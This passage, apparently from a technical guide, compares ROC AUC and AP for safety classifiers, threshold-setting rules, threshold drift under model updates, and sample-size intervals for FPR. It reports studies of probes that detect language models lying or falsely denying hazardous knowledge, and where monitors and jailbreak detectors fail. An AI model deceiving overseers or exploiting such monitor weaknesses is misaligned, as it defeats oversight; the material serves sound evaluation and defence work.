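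Richardson and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of prevalence from AP by subtracting the chance level, by dividing by it, and by rescaling so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect ranking 1. None of these worked. In the table above, subtracting the chance level gives the first classifier 0.34, 0.43 and 0.25 as prevalence falls, and the second 0.24, 0.15 and 0.02. Dividing by the chance level raises the first from 1.7 to 26 but the second only from 1.5 to 3.0. The effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve, so no single correction suits both. Recalculating precision at every threshold for a common prevalence, as Siblini and colleagues do, avoids the problem but requires the full ranking.

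ROC AUC has its own weakness, which is that adding easy negatives raises it. This may explain why so many researchers believe that imbalance inflates it. In a second experiment, on predicting which parts of an antibody bind to their target, Richardson and colleagues added copies of the lowest-scoring negative. ROC AUC rose towards 1 and AP stayed the same. Adding 90 benign items to the bottom of the ten-item ranking from earlier (H H B H B B H B B B) has the same effect. ROC AUC rises from 0.833 to 0.990, while AP stays at 0.830. A developer who pads a safety test set with obviously harmless prompts will therefore get a high ROC AUC. As Richardson and colleagues argue, the high score correctly reflects an easier test, but a reader who sees only the ROC AUC cannot tell how easy the test was.

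The antibody data also show that a small gap in ROC AUC is not always caused by class imbalance. A specialised model had a ROC AUC of 0.89 and a simple baseline had 0.87, but their AP values differed more, at 0.74 and 0.65. When Richardson and colleagues resampled the data to equal class sizes, the ROC AUCs did not change. The models differed mainly among the highest-scoring items, where AP gives mistakes more weight.

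### How each metric weights a ranking mistake

McDermott and colleagues put this difference in weighting into a formula. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen harmful item, FPR(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and q(t) the share of all items flagged at that threshold. If E stands for the average over harmful items, their Theorem 1 states that

ROC AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × E[FPR(t) / q(t)]

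Both metrics average the false positive rates measured at each harmful item, but AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of items flagged. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so AUPRC gives more weight to false positives there.

In the ten-item ranking, the false positive rates at the four harmful items are 0, 0, 1/6 and 1/2. They average 1/6, so ROC AUC is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The shares of all items flagged at those same points are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Dividing each false positive rate by the corresponding share gives 0, 0, 0.42 and 0.71, which average 0.283. Multiplying that average by 0.6, the share of benign items, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.830, the AP calculated earlier.

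Theorem 2 concerns single mistakes. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a benign item ranked immediately above a harmful one, and correct it by swapping the two. Let f₁ be the classifier after correcting a lower-scored mistake, and f₂ the same classifier after correcting a higher-scored one instead. The theorem states that

ROC AUC(f₁) = ROC AUC(f₂) and AUPRC(f₁) < AUPRC(f₂).

The ten-item ranking contains two such mistakes, at ranks 3 and 4 and at ranks 6 and 7:

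| Ranking | ROC AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Original: H H B H B B H B B B | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Ranks 3 and 4 swapped: H H H B B B H B B B | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| Ranks 6 and 7 swapped: H H B H B H B B B B | 0.875 | 0.854 |

Either correction puts one more of the 24 pairs in the right order. The upper correction raises AP by 0.063, and the lower one raises it by 0.024.

However, the second half of Theorem 2 does not hold for every ranking. The ranking B B B B H H H H H B H has mistakes at ranks 4 and 5 and at ranks 10 and 11. Correcting the upper mistake raises AP by 0.0083, and correcting the lower one raises it by 0.0091. The gain in AP is m / (k(k + 1)) divided by the total number of harmful items, where k is the rank of the benign item and m is the number of harmful items in the top k + 1. Further down the ranking, k(k + 1) usually grows faster than m, but here m jumps from 1 to 6. AP therefore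 strongly tends to give more weight to mistakes near the top, but not always.

McDermott and colleagues base their advice on these weights. If nobody knows how a classifier will be used, they see no reason to value one correction over another, so they recommend ROC AUC. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for costly tests. When missed cases do serious harm, they also recommend ROC AUC, because the operator will set a low threshold and ranking mistakes among the highest-scoring cases won't affect which cases are missed.

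That last recommendation is a better argument against AP than for ROC AUC. Suppose an operator has to catch 95% of the harmful items among 100,000, of which 1% are harmful. Saito and Rehmsmeier's classifier with good early retrieval would have to flag about 82,000 items, and the one with poor early retrieval about 53,000. The second classifier is the better choice here, but AP is more than eight times as high for the first, and ROC AUC is 0.80 for both. Comparing their FPRs at 95% recall, 81% for the first and 53% for the second, identifies the better classifier.

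### Groups with different prevalence

AP's extra weight on the highest-scored items can also favour some groups of people over others. For example, a safety classifier might screen prompts in two languages, with harmful prompts more common in one. Harmful prompts in that language then tend to get the highest scores, so correcting ranking errors within that language tends to raise AP most.

McDermott and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers the extreme case in which one group has perfectly calibrated scores and a prevalence that approaches zero, while the other group stays the same. The probability that the correction with the largest gain in AUPRC involves only items from the other group then approaches 1. The proof assumes that correcting the highest-scored mistake always gives the largest gain, but the eleven-item ranking above is a counterexample.

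They then simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, each with a ROC AUC of about 0.85, and improved the ranking step by step. In one version, they corrected one mistake at a time. Choosing corrections by AP improved the higher-prevalence group far more, while using ROC AUC improved both groups about equally. This result is partly built into the procedure, because the AP method corrected the highest-scored mistake.

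The other version is better evidence. At each step, the researchers shuffled the ranking slightly in several random ways and kept the ranking with the best overall metric. The ROC AUC of the lower-prevalence group fell when they selected by AP, but it rose in both groups when they selected by ROC AUC. However, with 100 items per group, the lower-prevalence group had only about one positive item in each simulated dataset.

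McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four real datasets, covering income, reoffending, law exams and deaths in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether a high overall AP went with more accurate ranking in the higher-prevalence group, and whether this link was stronger than for a high overall ROC AUC. AP favoured the higher-prevalence group where prevalence differed more, but there was no consistent pattern where the groups had similar prevalence.

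The rank correlation between the difference in prevalence and the size of the effect was strong (0.905), but it came from only eight combinations of dataset and attribute. The largest ratio between two groups' prevalences was about 2.8, compared with 5 in the simulations. The effect is a good reason to report results for each group separately, which would also reveal unequal performance in a classifier chosen by ROC AUC.

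### Research on model internals

Some researchers want to know whether a model's activations contain a certain kind of information, with no deployment in mind. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) argue for ROC AUC in this setting. They trained several kinds of probe to detect lies and tested them on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data. They chose ROC AUC as their main metric because it measures how well a probe separates lies from truthful answers without depending on a threshold. They also reported recall at a threshold of 0.5.

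Their results on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model, support the choice. In one test, the model gave wrong answers to questions about biological and cyber hazards, although it had shown that it could answer them correctly. Three probes that read an early layer had almost the same ROC AUC (0.64, 0.64 and 0.62) but very different recall (0.96, 0.39 and 0.00). They ranked the answers about equally well, but recall alone would suggest that one had found a clear signal and another had found nothing. On a deeper layer, the first kind of probe had a recall of 0.76 but a ROC AUC of 0.31, so its apparent success came from flagging most answers, including truthful ones.

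ROC AUC can also show that a classifier's scores are informative but reversed. In another test, the model falsely denied knowing how to carry out hazardous tasks, and the same kind of probe had a ROC AUC of 0.14 on the early layer. Reversing its scores would give 0.86. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the probe had learned a feature that runs in the opposite direction for this kind of lie. To use the probe here, an operator would need labelled examples showing that its scores should be reversed.

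ROC AUC measures how well a particular probe extracts information, and the activations may contain much more, so a value near 0.5 does not show that the information is absent. When the model had to keep a user's gender secret, this kind of probe had a ROC AUC of 0.40 on the early layer and 0.56 on the deeper one. A probe trained on examples of the same secret-keeping task reached 1.00, although it read the activations after a follow-up question rather than during the original answer.

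Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false positives, but leave that to future work. Their ROC AUCs provide evidence about how models represent lies, but little about whether any of the probes would make a usable monitor.

### Comparing results across datasets

ROC AUC is also the better starting point for comparing results from test sets with different prevalences, because its chance level is always 0.5. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists benchmarks in which anomalies make up from 0.19% to 90% of the items, so the chance level of AP ranges from about 0.002 to 0.90.

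The chance level can differ even within one dataset. In MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial products, 73% of the test images show a defect but only 3.3% of the pixels are part of one, so chance-level AP is 0.73 for a detector that scores images and 0.033 for one that scores pixels. The same problem arises with AI agents when one study scores whole runs and another scores single steps.

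ROC AUC has the same chance level on every test set, but it also depends on the mix of benign items, so one test can be harder than another. It is safest to compare two classifiers on the same items.

### When the operator knows more

AP is most useful when an operator knows the prevalence and can review only a limited number of items. Suppose again that 1% of 100,000 items are harmful, and reviewers can check 1,000. They would see about 291 harmful items with Saito and Rehmsmeier's classifier that has good early retrieval, and about 38 with the one that has poor early retrieval. An operator comparing AP at that prevalence (0.256 against 0.030) would choose the right classifier, while ROC AUC is the same for both.

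But AP averages over the whole ranking, including parts that reviewers will never reach. The ranking H H B B B B B B H H has a lower AP than H B H H H B B B B B (0.683 against 0.804) and a lower ROC AUC (0.500 against 0.875). If reviewers can check only two items, though, the first ranking gives them two harmful ones and the second gives them one. An operator who knows the review budget can instead count the harmful items within it.

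Partial AUC can also include thresholds that flag far more cases than can be tested. Richardson and colleagues imagine a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, and suggest comparing models by partial AUC up to an FPR of 10%. If most of the antibodies are unsuitable, that range extends to nearly 10,000 false positives, about a hundred times the number of antibodies the researcher can test.

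Some failures that researchers blame on ROC AUC would not show up in AP either. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained models on the records of 17,018 patients admitted to Brazilian hospitals with COVID-19. One model predicted which patients would need dialysis (9.5% did). Its ROC AUC was 0.928, but at a threshold of 0.5 it identified only 37.2% of the patients who needed it, with a precision of 0.539. Ventura and colleagues conclude that ROC AUC alone is insufficient for imbalanced data.

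The conclusion is sound, but the low recall came mainly from the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the same kind of model identified 83.7% of the dialysis patients, while precision fell to 0.400 and the FPR rose from 3.4% to 13.2%. The ranking, with a ROC AUC of 0.930, was already good enough for much higher recall. Replacing ROC AUC with AP would not have revealed the threshold problem, because neither metric depends on the threshold.

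ROC AUC reflected a severe decline in a second model, which predicted deaths, although Ventura and colleagues describe the metric as insensitive there too. After they discarded many of the survivors from the model's training data, its F1 score for deaths fell from 0.721 to 0.345. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.945 to 0.809, which they call a modest reduction, but this means the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 5.5% to 19.1%, so the ranking had become much worse.

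## How is a threshold chosen, and does it hold on new data?

Operators usually choose a threshold by scoring a labelled validation set and applying a rule, such as maximising F1 or flagging at most 1% of benign items, then use that threshold on new data. Different rules can give very different thresholds for the same scores, and a threshold that meets its target on the validation set can miss it badly on new data. In one recent case, a threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts flagged 15% of them after an update to the underlying model.

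### Six rules applied to the same scores

Suppose a validation set has 10,000 prompts, 300 of them harmful. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the classifier gives only eight different scores and that they are perfectly calibrated. For example, 40 of the 100 prompts that score 0.40 are harmful.

| Score | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 20 |
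| 0.40 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 760 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 1,485 |
| 0.00 | 0 | 7,200 |

Six common rules give six different thresholds on these scores. The last column assumes that missing a harmful prompt is ten times as bad as flagging a benign one, which counts as one unit.

| Rule | Lowest score flagged | Recall | FPR | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of at most 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.05% | 0.950 | 2,055 |
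| Precision of at least 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.450 | 0.15% | 0.900 | 1,665 |
| Default threshold of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.36% | 0.825 | 1,385 |
| Maximum F1 | 0.40 | 0.683 | 0.98% | 0.683 | 1,045 |
| Minimum expected cost | 0.20 | 0.817 | 2.63% | 0.490 | 805 |
| Maximum recall minus FPR | 0.05 | 0.950 | 10.46% | 0.219 | 1,165 |

If the operator sets a maximum FPR or a minimum precision, they choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit, because it gives the highest recall. The default threshold of 0.5 flags every prompt scored as more likely to be harmful than benign. With calibrated scores, this threshold maximises accuracy, with 170 mistakes here.

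F1 equals 2 × TP divided by the sum of the number of prompts flagged and the number harmful. Flagging one more prompt with a probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if p is more than half the current F1. The best F1 in the example is 0.683, so maximizing F1 means flagging prompts that score above 0.34.

Recall minus FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index, gives the 300 harmful prompts the same total weight as the 9,700 benign ones. Flagging the prompts at a given score raises the index whenever the share of them that is harmful exceeds the 3% prevalence. Choosing the threshold that maximizes the index therefore catches 285 harmful prompts but produces 1,015 false alarms.

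Some of these thresholds depend on prevalence. If harmful prompts became ten times rarer, recall and FPR at each threshold would stay the same, so the FPR cap and Youden's index would still give thresholds of 0.95 and 0.05. But the threshold for maximum F1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.80, and the one for minimum cost from 0.20 to 0.60. No threshold would meet the precision floor, because even among prompts that score 0.95, only 65% would be harmful.

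### The cost rule

The cost rule compares the expected costs of flagging an item and allowing it. Let p be the probability that the item is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a benign item and C_FN the cost of allowing a harmful one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the item costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and allowing it costs p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

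which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the rule flags scores of 0.20 and above in the example.

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, and most guard models' scores are not. An operator can instead calculate the total cost at every threshold on a validation set, weighted to match the prevalence in real traffic, and choose the threshold with the lowest cost.

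Kramár and colleagues similarly chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation prompts, with a weight of 50 on the FPR for ordinary traffic and 5 on the share of attacks missed. Because the weights apply to rates rather than individual prompts, the relative weight of one miss and one false alarm depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as about 100 false alarms, even though the weight on the FPR is ten times larger.

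An earlier version of their study gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weighting, the probe design they eventually selected had an FPR of 0.2% on ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.7% under the final weights. But it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%, and 39% of multi-turn attacks instead of 26%.

### Recall first or false alarms first

Few developers quantify how bad each kind of mistake is, and developers disagree about which is worse. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) consider missed harmful content a greater risk than false alarms, so their ICLR workshop paper, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ranks 14 guard models by recall. They tested the models on 79,331 text samples, 54.7% of them harmful. The table shows some of the results, with FPRs calculated from the reported precision and recall.

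| Guard model | Recall | Precision | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | 7% |
| Llama Guard | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

Qwen Guard labels each item "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", so an operator can choose between two thresholds. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" items as unsafe, which ranked the model first. It would have ranked tenth if they had counted those items as safe. At an FPR of about 7%, Qwen Guard catches almost twice as much harmful content as GPT-OSS Safeguard, so its lead is not only the result of a low threshold.

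The false positive rate of 46% shows the weakness of ranking filters by recall alone, since a filter that flagged everything would come first. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary requests, because the benign samples all come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text rated automatically for toxicity from 0 to 1, and about four in five are rated between 0.3 and the cut-off of 0.5.

This choice depends even more on prevalence. On the benchmark, lowering the threshold to count "controversial" as unsafe catches slightly more than one extra harmful item for each extra false alarm. If one item in 1,000 were harmful and the FPRs stayed the same, the lower threshold would cause about 1,050 extra false alarms for each extra harmful item caught. An operator would then prefer it only if they considered a miss over 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

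Companies that filter mostly benign traffic often choose a threshold by first setting a limit on false alarms. One example is Anthropic, whose classifiers block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. This increase, about 19 extra refusals, was not statistically significant.

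In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds in several experiments so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports 0.05%, but as the refusal rate on harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

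When harmful traffic is much rarer than flagged traffic, the share of all traffic flagged is close to the FPR, so an operator can estimate the FPR without labelling any traffic. If 0.01% of traffic were harmful and the system flagged 0.05% of everything, harmful items could account for at most a fifth of the flags, and the FPR would be between 0.04% and 0.05%, whatever the recall. If 0.04% of traffic were harmful, which is still low, the same flag rate could mean an FPR anywhere from 0.01% to 0.05%. The operator can't estimate recall from the flag rate and has to measure it on known attacks.

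A cascade can set one stage's threshold for high recall and the next stage's for few false alarms. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier's threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. That classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a stronger one, which flagged only 0.1% of WildChat at its own threshold. Anthropic explains that more false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it escalates conversations instead of refusing them.

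### The rank rule

An operator who wants to cap the FPR at a target α can set the threshold from benign items alone. The rank rule takes n benign calibration items that played no part in training, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up. The classifier then flags only items that score above the cut-off, not those that equal it. With 100 calibration scores and a target of 5%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 95.95, so the cut-off is the 96th lowest score and four scores are above it.

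The rule works because a new benign item from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the order. Five of those places are above the cut-off, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/101, or 4.95%. Ties can only lower this probability. With too few calibration items, k is larger than n and no cut-off qualifies, so a target of 1% requires at least 99 items.

However, the 4.95% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. About 44% of sets of 100 would give a true FPR above 5%, and one in 20 would give a true FPR above 8.9%. Gao uses a stricter version of the rule, which keeps the FPR within the target with 95% confidence. With 100 benign cases and a target of 5%, the cut-off is the second-highest score instead of the fifth-highest. This target requires at least 59 benign cases, because with 58, even using the highest score as the cut-off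 would leave a 5.1% chance of an FPR above 5%.

Both versions assume new benign items come from the same source as the calibration items. The stricter one also assumes the items are independent, but *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that real traffic is correlated in time, for instance because one conversation produces many messages. Neither version limits the FPR for any particular topic or group of users, or guarantees any recall.

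Gao applied the stricter rule to monitors that read a model's activations and compared the intended and actual FPRs on four benchmarks. For agents, the FPR is the share of cases in which at least one safe attempt triggers an alarm.

| Benchmark | Benign calibration cases | Realised FPR, 5% target | Realised FPR, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 69 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Predicting refusals | 372 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
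| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

The rule kept the FPR within the target on the first two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, moving the cut-off from the second-highest to the fifth-highest calibration score raised the number of false alarms from 0 to 14 in 75 cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, so the test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks. A monitor that also used the text visible to the agent's overseers had a slightly higher FPR of 20.0%. ST-WebAgentBench had too few calibration cases for either target, so the monitor raised no alarms there. Gao counts this as an abstention, not as an FPR of zero.

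### When the ranking survives but the scores shift

A threshold can fail on new data even if the classifier still ranks items as well as before. Suppose benign and harmful scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 2. A threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1% and a recall of 37%. If every score rises by 1, the ROC AUC stays at 0.92, but the FPR rises to 9% and recall to 75%.

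In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found very similar changes in real models. They trained probes on a model's activations, set each threshold for an FPR of 1%, then replaced the model with a later release without changing the probe or threshold. Of the 18 comparisons, the table shows the one with the largest rise in FPR and the only one with a large fall.

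| Update | ROC AUC before and after | Recall before and after | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 0.917 to 0.911 | 39.6% to 79.1% | Rose from 1.01% to 15.12% |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | 73.8% to 36.5% | Fell by about 95% |

The FPR at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons, but no ROC AUC changed by more than 0.006. Eight of those ten were among the nine comparisons in the study's first phase, which mostly replaced base models with chat models. The second phase compared later updates, but it also used different data and prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference between the phases.

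Across all the layers tested in the first phase, a check based on ROC AUC caught only 1.9% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved. A second check scores stored benign prompts with the new model and estimates the new FPR from the mean and standard deviation of those scores. It caught 91.8% of these cases and falsely flagged about 10% of the others. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels.

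A change in the benign prompts, like a change in the model, can alter the FPR at a fixed threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, to set thresholds for an FPR of 5%, then applied those thresholds to prompts from real users. For the MTK jailbreak detector, the FPR rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real-user prompts gave lower FPRs, so the small calibration sample does not explain the rise.

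Setting the threshold on real-user prompts brought the FPR on Llama-2 back to 5.4%, but detection fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier threshold was so low that it flagged almost a quarter of ordinary prompts, which accounted for much of the detector's apparent success.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests guardrails that compare texts for similarity. The chosen threshold flagged none of the 192 benign calibration replies from each of two models, but on replies with new task templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. Raising the threshold to meet the calibration target had also reduced the number of harmful cases detected for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1.

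Prompt length can move scores in either direction. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, presumably because the average diluted a short harmful request. One design that uses the highest-scoring tokens flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82.1% of ordinary long ones. A long prompt gives such a probe many more chances of a high score. A separate threshold for long prompts might help, but only if the probe still ranks attacks above benign prompts of the same length.

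Changes in prevalence are easier to correct if the operator knows the new value. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that handle only the cases they are confident about. When the share of out-of-scope requests in one test rose to 30%, the old policy's precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting for the new share restored it to 0.935, although the system then handled only 45.5% of cases. Reweighting did not help when the relationship between inputs and correct outcomes changed. Correcting for that change required fresh labels, and after a larger change even a recalibrated system declined every case.

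### When the ranking fails

Changing the threshold cannot fix a classifier that can no longer tell harmful items from benign ones. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four open language models. The training lies all came from one setting, in which the model was instructed to deceive. With full access to the model's layers and the most training data, the average ROC AUC was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge. With the bell curves used earlier, this drop in AUC would reduce recall at 1% FPR from 83% to 4%.

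The ROC AUC was about 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance, on one kind of lie, in which the model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. More training data of the original kind usually made results on new lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which is absent from some of the other settings.

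An operator can distinguish the two kinds of failure by calculating ROC AUC on labelled examples from the new data. If the AUC is close to its old value, choosing a new threshold on new benign items may be enough. If it has fallen sharply, the classifier needs retraining or replacing. Both failures can happen together, as they did when Akinrele and Gowda tested their detectors on prompts from new sources.

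Results at a single threshold don't show why a detector performs poorly on new data. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* reports tests of version 2 of Meta's detector, apparently using the 86-million-parameter model that is the default in Mozilla.ai's software. The software flags a prompt if "malicious" is the more probable of two labels, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. Recall was 97.3% on attacks from the Gandalf dataset, and the FPR was 3.2% on the benign prompts of the NotInject dataset. But F1 was only 0.235 on Deepset's prompt-injection set, despite the high recall at 1% FPR on Meta's own test.

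An F1 of 0.235 means that precision, recall or both were at most 0.235. If every flag was correct, the detector caught only 13% of the attacks. A lower threshold might have caught many more, but nobody can tell without a ROC AUC or the scores themselves. The labels may also contribute, because version 2 focuses on explicit attacks and may not be designed to flag everything Deepset counts as an injection.

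### When the definition of harm changes

A threshold can also become wrong when an operator changes the policy on what counts as harmful. Harsh and colleagues varied the toxicity rating above which a RealToxicityPrompts sample counted as harmful, while keeping the guard models' decisions the same. Raising that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of harmful samples in the whole benchmark from 90.6% to 24.5%, lowered Qwen Guard's precision from 0.965 to 0.338, and raised its recall from 0.712 to 0.923.

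*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, FlexBench, to test whether changing the threshold is enough. Annotators sorted 4,000 prompts and responses into five severity levels, from benign to extreme. A strict policy allows only benign items, a moderate one also allows low-severity items, and a loose one allows everything below high severity. For each policy, the researchers chose a new threshold for each guard model on validation data. They also trained a model, FlexGuard, to give a severity score from 0 to 100. The table gives F1 on prompts and the calculated F1 of a filter that flags everything.

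| | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful prompts | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Part of Qwen3Guard's decline is expected, because harmful prompts are rarer under the looser policies and F1 depends on prevalence. But prevalence can't explain everything, because on responses, where the shares of harmful examples are the same, Qwen3Guard's F1 is lowest under the strict policy, at 69.2, and about 80 under the other two. Under the strict policy, Llama Guard 3 has exactly the F1 of a filter that flags everything, which suggests that the tuning set its threshold low enough to do so.

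Changing the threshold can adapt a classifier to a new policy only if its scores rank items by severity. Training on "safe" and "unsafe" labels teaches a model to separate the two groups under one policy, but does little to make it score severe cases above mild ones. FlexGuard's training rewards scores that match severity, so its thresholds can be set directly from the policy. Without tuning on validation data, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the strict, moderate and loose policies gave F1 scores of 80.6, 83.6 and 76.6 on prompts.

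## How many test examples do the numbers rest on?

Recall depends only on the harmful items in a test set and FPR only on the benign ones, so the total number of items is a poor guide to how precise either figure is. Akinrele and Gowda's main test set has 149 prompts, but only 40 are benign. A single false alarm gives an FPR of 2.5%, so "recall at 1% FPR" on this test set means recall with no false alarms.

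A threshold that gives no false alarms on 40 benign items can still give many in use. If an evaluator sets the threshold at the highest benign score and flags only items above it, the true FPR averages 1/41, or 2.4%, by the same reasoning as the rank rule. The true FPR exceeds 1% whenever all 40 items come from the lower 99% of benign scores, which happens in 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of such test sets.

Accuracy hides both counts. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn that records which don't separate false positives from false negatives can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. One of their examples is a safety monitor with two false positives, two false negatives and 49,996 correct decisions, an accuracy of 99.992%. If only 20 of those 50,000 decisions involved real danger, the monitor's recall would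 be 0.90, based on just those 20 cases.

### No false alarms

Suppose a classifier's true FPR at a fixed threshold is f. The probability that it allows n independent benign items without a false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 40 benign items, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its FPR is 7.2%. A classifier with a true FPR of 7.2% would produce that result one time in 20.

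The limit is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is about −f when f is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications. It also applies to missed attacks, so a filter that catches all 50 attacks in a test could have a true recall as low as 94%.

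To show that the FPR is below 1%, an evaluator needs n items, where 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 items. For 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995 items.

| Benign items | FPR if one is flagged | Upper 95% limit if none is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.10% |

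These are minimum sizes, and a good classifier can easily fail such a test. A classifier with a true FPR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 299 benign items. To show an FPR below 1%, an evaluator needs 473 items if one false alarm is allowed and 628 if two are.

The upper limit is not an estimate of the FPR. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that using such limits in further calculations to be conservative may backfire. For example, suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.90, 1% of traffic is harmful, and a test on 40 benign items produced no false alarms. That result is compatible with an FPR of 7.2%, which gives a precision of 0.11, and with an FPR of 0.1%, which gives a precision of 0.90. An operator who rejected the classifier because of the lower precision might be rejecting an excellent one. Testing more benign items would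 be better.

### Intervals for recall and FPR

Most classifiers make some mistakes on a test set, so their evaluators need an interval around a proportion other than zero. The textbook formula, the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n),

where p̂ is the observed proportion and n is its denominator. For recall, n is the number of harmful items, and for FPR it is the number of benign ones. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

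The Wald interval is least reliable for small proportions, which are the ones that matter most for FPRs. With no false alarms, it runs from 0 to 0. With a few, its reliability can rise and fall sharply as the sample grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true proportion is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of the total. Their upper limit is about 2.958/n, just above 0.5% for 591 items and just below it for 592.

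The Wilson interval is much more reliable:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

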